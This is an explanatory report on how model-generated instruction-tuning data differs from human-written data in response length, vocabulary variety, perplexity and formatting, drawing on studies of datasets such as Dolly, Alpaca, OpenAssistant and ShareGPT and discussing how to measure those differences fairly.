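# Length and quality biases in model-generated instruction-tuning data, compared with human-written data

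## Where the responses in instruction-tuning data come from

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer requests. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, gave instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3 with only its pretraining, it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Developers therefore train the pretrained model further on instructions paired with example responses, and it learns to answer new requests in a similar way.

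Language models now write most of the example responses in instruction-tuning data, though people once wrote nearly all of them. Model-written responses differ from human ones in length, detail, layout, variety and correctness, and a model trained on them tends to pick up the same characteristics. The size and direction of these differences depend on which model and which people are compared.

### The training step

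A training example consists of an instruction, sometimes with an input such as an article to summarise, and a target response. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the target response become more probable. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve open instruction datasets, give the loss that training minimises as

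$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k \in R} -\log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th token of the example, $x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}$ are the tokens before it, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the set of token positions in the response. A response token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The sum leaves out the instruction's tokens, a step known as masking, so the model uses them as context but is not trained to predict them. In a conversation with several turns, the sum includes only the assistant's turns.

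The sum weights all response tokens equally, whether they belong to a polite opening, a heading, a bullet point or the fact the user wanted, and no term in the formula measures truth or usefulness. Each response also ends with an end-of-text marker, which is a target token like any other and stops the model's output when the model is in use. The training responses therefore show the model when to stop as well as what to write.

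Preference training often follows SFT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, in which people rank several of the model's outputs after SFT on demonstrations, a second model (the reward model) learns from the rankings to score outputs, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce outputs that score higher. This later stage can also affect the length and style of an assistant's responses, which is one reason why researchers who want to isolate the effect of the SFT data usually study models trained with SFT alone.

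### Responses that people wrote

Early instruction collections reused datasets that language researchers had built for other purposes. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built the training data for their FLAN model from 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment classification. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. A template might read "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by the sentence, with the dataset's existing translation as the target response. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a dataset for classifying film reviews also yielded requests to write one. For classification tasks, the researchers added the list of permitted answers to the prompt. The resulting responses resemble the original benchmark answers, which were labels, short phrases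 or a sentence or two and were not written as replies to a person's question.

Writing responses from scratch is slower. In early 2023 the software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write question-and-answer dialogue, summaries and creative prose, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The resulting dataset, Dolly, has about 15,000 instruction-response pairs in eight categories. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, which was allowed for some categories. It kept its guidelines short so that people would finish the task, and it warns in its description of the data that this may have made the dataset somewhat less consistent.

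OpenAssistant used more than 13,500 volunteers for the same job. They wrote prompts and replied in the role of the assistant, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and they rated and ranked one another's replies. The guidelines called for polite, helpful, concise and friendly replies. Contributors earned points, with more for replies that others ranked highly. Kilcher and colleagues note that a small number of very active users supplied a significant share of the messages, so the dataset's "human" style partly reflects how those few people write. The volunteers' replies are on average more than twice as long as the Databricks employees' responses, although both groups wrote by hand for the same general purpose.

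A cheaper method is to select good answers that people have already posted. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,000 examples to test whether a small, carefully curated set would suffice. They hypothesized that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Three quarters of the examples came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a creative-writing forum on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 responses themselves in a deliberately uniform tone and adapted the last 50 examples from an existing task collection.

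Zhou and colleagues filtered Stack Exchange answers to match the style of a helpful AI assistant. They discarded answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. They also removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. People wrote all of these responses, but the filter shaped their length and style, and an unfiltered sample of forum answers would look quite different.

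### Responses that models wrote

Much later work descends from the Self-Instruct pipeline. Wang, Kordi and colleagues wanted to tune GPT-3 with very little human writing, so they had the model generate its own training data. GPT-3 was therefore both the teacher, the model that writes the responses, and the student, the model that trains on them. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, to start the process, which then ran in a loop.

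1. The researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool and had it write new ones. Six of the eight came from the human seeds and two from earlier model output, for the sake of variety.
2. They had GPT-3 sort each new instruction into classification or other tasks, after showing it 31 sorted examples.
3. GPT-3 then wrote an input and a response for each instruction. For most tasks it wrote the input first. For classification tasks this order gave lopsided data (asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, the model usually wrote correct ones), so there GPT-3 wrote the possible labels first and then an input to fit each.
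4. Filters removed weak material. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7; ROUGE-L measures how much of two texts' wording runs in the same order. Other rules threw out instructions that mentioned images or graphs, duplicate examples, identical inputs with conflicting responses, and responses that merely repeated the input.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-response examples. None of the filters tests whether a response is right. One author checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. The researchers argued that most of the faulty examples could still be useful for training because they had the right format or were partly right.

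*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Stanford, started with the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct but used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had already been trained on human feedback. The student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model. According to Stanford's notes on the code, the group also wrote a new prompt with explicit requirements, generated twenty tasks per request, stopped handling classification tasks separately, and kept one example per instruction where Self-Instruct had kept two or three. Generating the resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500.

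In Self-Instruct, the model wrote instructions and responses in separate steps. In Alpaca, it wrote the instruction, input and response together, as items in a list of twenty, rather than answering one person in a chat. The prompt also required every response to be shorter than 100 words. Taori and colleagues observed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. The word limit is a second possible cause, and the two can't be distinguished from the finished dataset. The same sentence setting the limit appears in the data-generation prompts printed in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) and *Evolution without Large Models* (2025). Short responses in this family of datasets may therefore be partly due to a limit that a person wrote into the prompt.

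Some instruction-tuning data comes from logged conversations with commercial models. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a university team collected about 70,000 of these conversations and converted the web pages back into Markdown (a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type), which kept ChatGPT's layout in the training text. The team removed some poor or inappropriate samples and trained LLaMA on the rest, computing the loss only on the chatbot's side. The requests came from real users, but only from those who thought an exchange worth posting, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of what people ask.

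### Human-written, human-labelled, and mixtures

"Human data" can mean human-written data, in which people composed the responses, or human-labelled data, in which people rated responses or chose between them. A model may have written all the responses in human-labelled data, and the rankings used to train a reward model are usually labels on model output. OpenAssistant contains both kinds, since its volunteers wrote replies and also ranked them. Model-generated responses can also reflect human feedback to some extent. Those in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, which was trained on such feedback, whereas Self-Instruct used a GPT-3 model that was not.

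Instructions and responses also need separate labels, because many datasets take them from different places.

| Dataset | Source of the instructions | Source of the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Researchers' templates over existing inputs | Existing task datasets | 62 datasets |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | about 15,000 pairs |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers, with some synthetic messages | 161,443 messages |
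| LIMA | Mostly forum users and the researchers | Mostly forum and wikiHow writers and the researchers | 1,000 pairs |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 | 82,439 examples |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples |
| GPT4-Alpaca | As in Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,000 examples |
| ShareGPT, as used for Vicuna | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | about 70,000 conversations |

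Dataset catalogues can mislead readers about who wrote the responses. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists ShareGPT as human-generated, alongside Dolly and OpenAssistant. That label is correct for ShareGPT's prompts, which are what the survey classifies, but ChatGPT wrote the responses.

The human-written data also includes some synthetic text. OpenAssistant's total includes 8,576 messages that the project marks as synthetic, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools to enter text. GPT4-Alpaca is useful for comparison because it keeps Alpaca's instructions and replaces the responses with GPT-4's, so any difference between the two datasets comes from the teacher model or how it was prompted.

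### What counts as a bias

In this report, a bias is a systematic difference from a stated reference. Alpaca's responses are on average longer than those in the later Flan collection but shorter than those in Dolly or OpenAssistant, so whether they are "too short by human standards" depends on which human-written dataset they are compared with.

Three references are in common use. The first is human-written responses, which have the difficulty just described. The second is a commercial model's responses, as when Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca's answers with ChatGPT's. This comparison suited projects that aimed to match ChatGPT, but a commercial model's responses have their own tendencies. The third is the response the user needs, which matters most in practice but is the hardest to measure because it varies with the request. For example, someone who asks for the capital of Tanzania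 needs one word, while someone planning a move there may need several pages.

A difference from either of the first two references is not necessarily a defect. If a model writes a recipe as numbered steps where a forum user would have written a paragraph, its response differs from the human reference but may well help the cook. Alpaca's answer that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania is a defect regardless of length, because Dodoma replaced it as the capital in 1974.

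Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, researchers often estimate quality with an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against fixed reference responses. In the AlpacaEval test, for example, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, on a set of only 50 comparisons. Agreement at that level makes the judge a reasonable substitute for crowd workers, but both may be influenced by something other than what the user needs, most obviously length.

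## How response length differs between datasets

In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues measured response length for all twelve datasets. The table lists nine of them, from the shortest average response to the longest.

| Dataset | Who or what wrote the responses | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | OpenAI's davinci-002 | 23.6 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 |
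| Flan V2 | Existing task datasets | 31.2 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 91.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 212.5 |
| ShareGPT | Various models, mainly ChatGPT | 357.8 |

These figures are almost certainly tokens per reply, although the study doesn't state the unit. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), which needed realistic workloads, recounted two of the datasets with a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Its means were 60 tokens for Alpaca's responses and 311 for ShareGPT's, 7% and 13% below the 2023 figures. ShareGPT conversations average 3.2 exchanges, so the 2023 figure for ShareGPT would be above 1,000 if it counted whole conversations.

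OpenAI's earlier models wrote the responses in Unnatural Instructions, Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which are shorter than those people wrote from scratch for Dolly and OpenAssistant. Responses from chat-tuned models are mostly longer than these human-written ones. GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions are two and a half times as long as text-davinci-003's, and longer than Dolly's responses but not OpenAssistant's. ShareGPT's responses are longer than those in both human datasets. ChatGPT also wrote Baize's replies, but they are shorter than even Alpaca's. Flan V2 is human-written too, but its responses are old benchmark answers and are about as short as Self-Instruct's.

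Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the only two datasets in the table with the same instructions. In every other pair, both the instructions and the writers differ, so the table alone can't show how much of the difference in response length is due to the writer. For example, a ShareGPT user who asked for a whole program would have received a long reply from almost any competent writer.

### People and models answering the same prompts

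A cleaner test is to have models answer prompts that people have already answered. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) did this with Dolly in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They set aside a tenth of the dataset for testing and collected model responses to the remaining prompts, about 13,500. They used twelve models in three size brackets: 5 to 15 billion parameters, 50 to 150 billion, and over 400 billion. In each bracket, a Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt, and three models from other developers each answered a random quarter of them. Every model had the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and could write at most 1,024 tokens.

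The employees' responses averaged 78.5 tokens and the models' averaged 243.2, about three times as many. The table shows the employees and seven of the twelve models.

| Writer | Mean tokens | Median tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks employees | 78.5 | 44 | 128.7 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 164.9 | 94 | 160.6 |
| Command R+ | 188.3 | 101 | 190.7 |
| GPT-4o | 216.5 | 164 | 178.8 |
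| Llama-3.1-405B | 237.0 | 160 | 203.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 248.0 | 183 | 212.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300.9 | 113 | 341.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 307.8 | 228 | 248.8 |

All twelve models' responses were more than twice as long as the employees', by both mean and median. The employees' response lengths also varied more relative to their mean. Half of their responses had 44 tokens or fewer, but a few long ones raised the mean to 78.5. For ten of the twelve models, the standard deviation was smaller than the mean, so their responses clustered more closely around a typical length.

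Schaffelder and Gatt report that mean response length rises with model size, from 227.8 tokens in the small bracket to 248.4 in the medium and 253.3 in the large. Llama supplied four sevenths of the responses in each bracket, so these averages depend heavily on one model family. If each model counts equally, the rise is steeper, at about 213, 247 and 266 tokens. The Llama models show no such trend, with means of 248.0, 250.7 and 237.0 tokens from the smallest (8 billion parameters) to the largest (405 billion). Responses from the two Qwen models do get longer with size, from 253.9 to 288.9 tokens. With only four models in each bracket, the choice of developers could explain the rise just as well as model size.

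### What the extra length consists of

When a model's response is longer than a person's, the extra text might be useful or might be padding. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) looked into this in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* because longer responses use more energy. They ran 12 models on 1,024 questions from each of five datasets that come with reference answers. People wrote the reference answers in four of the datasets, including Dolly. The fifth, GooAQ, uses the answers that Google displays above its search results.

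On all five datasets, all 12 models averaged more tokens than the references. The references in Dolly averaged 68.3 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to that with 78.2, while GPT-4o mini averaged 123.3 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 539.8. The ratios are much larger on TweetQA, a set of factual questions about tweets, where the references average four tokens and the models average between 12.7 and 1,671.7. But TweetQA's references are minimal answers by design, and a full sentence with the same content would be several times as long.

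Two of the researchers then hand-labelled each stretch of text in 500 responses by its function. On average, the core answer took up about 42% of a response. Additional helpful information accounted for about 21%, irrelevant text for 18%, explanation for 11.5% and pleasantries such as offers of further help for about 5%. Some users would want the additional information and the explanations. The irrelevant text is harder to justify, and it was concentrated in certain models, including Phi-3 and Llama 3. The two annotators agreed reasonably well on the 50 responses they both labelled, but they found it hard to separate repeated information from the answer itself, so the percentages are approximate.

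### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Averages for newer open datasets are harder to find and interpret, partly because these datasets combine many sources. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a mix of 939,344 prompts from the Allen Institute for AI that later projects have used widely. Its developers kept existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the others. They show a histogram of lengths by source, with prompt and response added together. A single mean would describe the sources poorly, because the mix contains about 90,000 examples from Flan V2, whose responses averaged 31.2 tokens in the 2023 count, and about 220,000 synthetic maths problems with multi-step solutions by GPT-4o.

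Conversations with several exchanges also make it harder to compare response lengths. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared the Tülu 3 mix with SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million examples for training small chat models. They found that 95% of Tülu 3 examples have a single exchange, while 70% of SmolTalk examples have several. A SmolTalk example can therefore be longer than a Tülu 3 example even if each of its replies is shorter.

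*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts, measured in the same way, for several existing instruction datasets machine-translated into Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal. The counts combine prompt and response. Translated Alpaca averages 201 tokens per example and translated Dolly 290. The project's 33,000-example subset of Hermes-217k, a large synthetic collection that covers code, maths and reasoning, averages 518. The newer synthetic data in Hermes is again longer than the human-written data in Dolly, but the subjects differ too.

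Reasoning traces are the biggest source of confusion in recent figures on response length. Many models now write out long reasoning before the answer, and chat products often hide or collapse it. A dataset built from such a model's output may contain the reasoning, the answer or both. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model from the Allen Institute, reports that the developers removed the traces from the data for the model's ordinary chat version. They also replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the teacher model changed while many of the prompts stayed the same.

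In Poddar and colleagues' figures for the Dolly questions, reasoning traces made up most of two models' output. A version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 586 tokens, of which 65% were reasoning, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same training averaged 669, of which 74% were reasoning. The visible answers were therefore about 206 and 175 tokens long, which is within the range of the ordinary chat models that Schaffelder and Gatt tested. The full outputs were nearly nine and ten times as long as Dolly's 68-token references, but the text that a user reads was about three times as long.

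The same problem affects claims about trends. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests sent to many companies' models through the service OpenRouter, found that the average output had almost tripled in length by late 2025. It attributes most of the growth to reasoning tokens, so the figure is weak evidence that visible answers grew nearly as much.

### Why the lengths differ

One likely cause is the teacher's own preference training. If people or LLM judges tend to choose the longer of two responses, that training rewards length and makes the teacher wordier. In the 2023 table, GPT-3 trained without human feedback wrote some of the shortest responses and GPT-4 wrote much longer ones, which fits this explanation. But these teachers also differed in size, ability and prompting, so the table cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

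Preference datasets differ in how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones. In the clinical conversations studied in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the chosen responses were systematically longer but did no better on safety. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The size of the gap therefore depends on who did the choosing and what they were choosing between.

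Reward models also vary in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school maths questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and a wrong one. It compared how often each reward model ranked the concise and verbose correct answers above the wrong one. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did better when the correct answer was verbose. Some newer ones did worse, which suggests that efforts to remove the bias towards long answers had gone too far. A teacher trained with such a reward model could write shorter answers than its developers intended.

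Current models still differ widely in how much they write. *Self-Refining Prompt Induction for Streaming Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports average output lengths for seven models that turned the same questions into database queries. Qwen3.8 27B used 191 tokens per question, GPT-6 Astra 240, Claude Opus 5.5 503 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,415. The models' tokenizers differ, and such counts can include reasoning, so the sevenfold range may be much narrower for the queries alone. Still, a developer's choice of teacher model affects the typical response length in the dataset, often unintentionally.

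The prompt can affect response length as much as the choice of teacher model. ChatGPT wrote the replies in Baize and most of those in ShareGPT, yet ShareGPT's replies are nearly seven times as long. Real users supplied the ShareGPT prompts, whereas ChatGPT generated both sides of the Baize conversations. Alpaca's prompt included an instruction to stay under 100 words. When Poddar and colleagues asked their models for only the minimal answer, response length fell by up to 88%.

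A prompt's effect on length is hard to predict, though. In the database study, replacing a basic prompt with one that added about 7,400 words of guidance made GPT-6 Astra's outputs 16% shorter and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's 158% longer. A developer who reuses a generation prompt with a new teacher can't assume it will affect length in the same way.

Token limits shorten some responses. Wang and colleagues split long ShareGPT conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, so a reply longer than that could not appear whole. Schaffelder and Gatt's limit of 1,024 tokens probably lowered some of their averages as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average is the most likely to have been affected, because its large standard deviation implies that some of its responses were very long. If any of these were cut off at the limit, its average would otherwise have been above 300.9.

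Longer responses take people more time to write. A rough conversion of the Dolly figures, at about 0.73 words per token, gives an average response of about 178 words for the models and 58 for the employees. Typing the extra 120 words at 40 words a minute would take three minutes per response, or about 750 hours over the 15,000 examples, not counting time for thought or research. For a model, the additional cost is small, and *Tulu 3* lists lower cost among the attractions of synthetic data.

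People write long responses when they have a reason to, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did under its points system. Selection can also raise the average length of human-written data, as with LIMA's minimum length for forum answers. The short human responses in Dolly reflect the conditions under which employees wrote them as much as how people naturally answer questions.

Dataset builders also have an incentive to choose longer model responses. *OpenDataArena* (2025) trained models on more than 120 open datasets and compared their test scores. Response length was the strongest positive predictor of a dataset's value, particularly in maths and science, where longer responses tend to contain more detailed reasoning. In code, shorter responses were associated with better results. These are correlations between datasets that differ in many other ways, but a builder who follows them will end up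 with longer responses in maths data. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 as a judge also favoured models trained on datasets with longer responses.

### How to measure length fairly

A fair comparison of response length requires every writer to answer the same prompts, word for word. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), researchers gave models questions that were identical except for how the numbers were written. One version of Qwen3.5-9B had a median response of 190 tokens with ordinary numbers and 520.5 with scientific notation. If such a small change can more than double the median response length, we cannot learn much about how long writers' responses tend to be by comparing two datasets with different instructions.

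Comparisons should also use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues, Schaffelder and Gatt, and Poddar and colleagues all measured the Databricks employees' responses and got means of 91.3, 78.5 and 68.3 tokens, respectively. The three groups used different portions of the dataset, and probably different tokenizers, so means can differ this much even when the writers are the same. The problem is worse across languages, because tokenizers tend to break less common languages into smaller pieces. Alpaca examples average about 92 tokens in English, by the 2023 count, and 201 in Lecorvé and colleagues' Wolof version. Words or characters are safer units when no common tokenizer is available, though they too can be problematic for code and for languages that don't put spaces between words.

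Mean response lengths should be reported with medians and some measure of spread. Among Schaffelder and Gatt's twelve models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-highest mean response length and the third-lowest median, because its responses were usually short but sometimes very long. A student model trained on them would see mostly short examples, although most of the tokens might come from the long ones. *TOUMAII* (2026), which presents 4.5 million pairs of responses for training models to use software tools, reports lengths more fully. It gives the mean, median, 90th and 99th percentiles and maximum separately for the conversation history, the tool descriptions and each of the two responses, all measured with the same tokenizer.

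A model's responses to the same prompt vary in length, so one response per prompt is a small sample. In *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025), 13 models answered each prompt ten times with fixed settings, across seven sets of prompts. The standard deviation of the ten lengths averaged between 7% and 45% of their mean, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model consistently gave the longest or shortest responses. Over thousands of prompts this variation largely averages out, but with a few dozen it could change which of two similar models has the longer average response.

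Researchers also need to count the responses that stopped only because they reached a token limit. Some are good answers cut short, which makes the average too low, while others come from models that got stuck repeating themselves, which makes it too high. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues set their limit at 15,000 tokens and found 956 prompt-model combinations in which at least one of the ten responses was apparently runaway output. These were under 1% of all combinations, but one 15,000-token response among a hundred would raise an average of 250 tokens to almost 400.

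Run-on responses may also explain why two studies report different lengths for the same model. On Dolly questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 540 tokens in Poddar and colleagues' tests and 248 in Schaffelder and Gatt's. Gemma-2-9B's averages were much closer, at 152 and 184. Poddar and colleagues allowed about twice as many tokens and used different generation settings. They also found a lot of irrelevant text in the Llama 3 responses, so some of the 540 tokens were probably written after the answer was complete.

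## How style, variety and correctness differ

Two responses of the same length can differ in vocabulary, layout and accuracy. Software can easily measure vocabulary and layout across a whole dataset, but checking accuracy usually requires reading the responses. Length also distorts several common measures of variety, so model-written responses can look repetitive partly because they are long.

### Measures of variety and style

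Suppose a dataset contains two answers about storing bread: "Keep the bread in a paper bag" and "Keep the bread in a cloth bag". The simplest measure of variety, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{different words}}{\text{all words}}$$

Each answer has a ratio of 7/7, or 1, because no word repeats. Together they have 14 words, 8 of them different, so the ratio falls to 0.57. The ratio falls as almost any text gets longer, because words such as "the" recur and new words become rarer. A 300-word response will therefore usually have a lower ratio than a 50-word response by the same writer.

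Two variants reduce this problem. *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) uses the moving-average type-token ratio, which averages the ratio over a sliding window of 50 words. One of the measures in *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is MTLD, the average number of consecutive words over which the ratio stays above a set value. Neither measure detects when a writer repeats one idea in different words.

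Self-BLEU measures how much responses overlap. It takes each response in turn and finds the share of its words and short word sequences that also occur in the other responses. Schaffelder and Gatt average the overlap for single words ($B_1$), pairs ($B_2$) and triples ($B_3$), then turn the result around so that a higher score means more variety:

$$\text{lexical diversity} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{B_1 + B_2 + B_3}{3}\right)$$

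In the second bread answer, 6 of the 7 words, 4 of the 6 pairs and 3 of the 5 triples also occur in the first. The average overlap is 0.71, so the diversity score is 29. Self-BLEU misses paraphrases, and would count "Store your loaf inside some cloth" as almost entirely new. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of responses, because each extra response adds chances for a match.

Embedding distance is meant to catch paraphrases. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is

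$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and a distance near 1 usually means the texts are unrelated. A dataset's semantic diversity is the average distance over many pairs of its texts. The measure can miss small differences that matter, such as a "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. For a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to an instruction $x$, it is

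$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the SFT loss per token. A popular misconception can have lower perplexity than a correct but rare name, so low perplexity doesn't mean that a response is good. Dividing by $N$ removes most of the effect of length, although one surprising token can still dominate the perplexity of a two-word answer.

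Vocabulary growth describes a whole dataset. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in the first $n$ tokens is roughly

$$V(n) = K \cdot n^{\beta}$$

where researchers fit $K$ and $\beta$ to the data. With $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the first 10,000 tokens contain 1,000 different words and the first 40,000 contain 2,000. A higher $\beta$ means that new words keep appearing at a faster rate, but misspellings count as new words too.

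Layout measures count bullet points, headings and bold text per response, per sentence or per word. The choice of unit can change which writer appears to use more formatting.

### Variety and perplexity in the Dolly comparison

Schaffelder and Gatt applied most of these measures to the Databricks employees' responses and to the twelve models' responses to the same prompts. The table shows results for the employees and seven of the models.

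| Writer | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | $K$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks employees | 89.15 | 0.9713 | 12.51 | 0.6178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.77 | 0.9565 | 21.19 | 0.5514 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.45 | 0.9351 | 27.29 | 0.5306 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 83.96 | 0.9611 | 16.42 | 0.5758 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.55 | 0.9537 | 28.26 | 0.5311 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.63 | 0.9448 | 21.75 | 0.5557 |
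| GPT-4o | 83.27 | 0.9539 | 21.00 | 0.5565 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.56 | 0.9361 | 24.88 | 0.5402 |

The employees had the highest lexical diversity. The study reports an average of 79.60 for the models, but weighting each model equally gives about 81.5. The lower figure probably reflects the large share of responses from Llama models, which scored lowest.

The study's main text describes these scores as comparing responses with one another, but according to its appendix, they measure diversity within individual responses. A longer response has more room to repeat itself, so some of the ten-point gap may come from the employees' much shorter responses. Length can't explain all the differences in score, though, because GPT-4o scored 3.7 points higher than Llama-3.1-405B with almost the same median length.

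Semantic diversity was 0.9713 for the employees and 0.9507 for the models. Both figures are close to 1 largely because the prompts cover unrelated subjects, so any writer's answers would differ widely in meaning. Comparing ten people's answers to one prompt with ten answers from one model would better test whether models repeat the same ideas, but Dolly has only one human answer per prompt.

The vocabulary curves show a clearer difference. At one million tokens, they imply about 64,000 different words for the employees and between 42,000 and 48,000 for the twelve models. But this comparison holds the number of tokens equal, not the number of responses. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to all 13,500 prompts contain about 3.3 million tokens, and its curve implies about 84,000 different words in total, compared with 66,000 for the employees. A student model trained on the full set of responses would therefore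 see a larger vocabulary from Llama-3.1-8B than from the employees, because the model's responses are longer.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the perplexity of each kind of text under two of the Llama models; higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on the employees'. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the corresponding medians were 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44. A perplexity of 1.32 corresponds to a typical token probability of 76%, and one of 7.04 to 14%. Before any further training, the smaller model's loss per token is therefore about seven times as high on a typical human response as on one of its own.

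Part of this gap arises because the models generated text with settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones, while people write under no such restriction. Medians are necessary for this comparison because a few human responses had enormous perplexities, which raised the smaller model's mean perplexity on the human responses to over 533,000.

The two commercial teachers among these twelve models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no more or less varied than the ten open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). Both fall within the open-weight models' range on lexical diversity, semantic diversity and $\beta$. Individual models differ more than the two groups do, and the rankings change with the measure. Gemma-2-9B has the highest lexical diversity of the twelve but the lowest semantic diversity. However, two commercial models are a small sample, and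 newer models have since replaced all twelve.

### Layout and consistency

Li and colleagues found that people used layout features such as lists and headings at least as often as GPT-3.5 and the larger of two Llama 2 models, although many readers associate these features with chatbots. They compared human answers with new answers from the three models, using 407 prompts from LIMA and 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange. On the LIMA prompts, people and the larger Llama 2 model each used 0.43 layout features per sentence, while GPT-3.5 used 0.26. On the coding questions, people used 0.42 and the models used between 0.22 and 0.28.

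By that count the models used no more formatting than people did, but the coding figures depend on what counts as a sentence. Human text on Stack Exchange averaged 124 words per sentence, presumably because the software treated blocks of code as prose, while GPT-3.5's averaged 46. Dividing by words instead gives about 0.34 layout features per 100 words for people and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 used more formatting by this measure. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how current teacher models format their answers.

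The same experiment shows how the type-token ratio can mislead. Li and colleagues calculated it for function words such as "the" and "because". People had a higher ratio than GPT-3.5 on the coding questions (62% against 34%) but a lower one on the LIMA prompts (32% against 48%). With MTLD, which depends less on length, the LIMA scores were almost equal (15.2 and 15.1), and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on the coding questions. Changing the measure or the prompts could therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions about who writes more varied prose.

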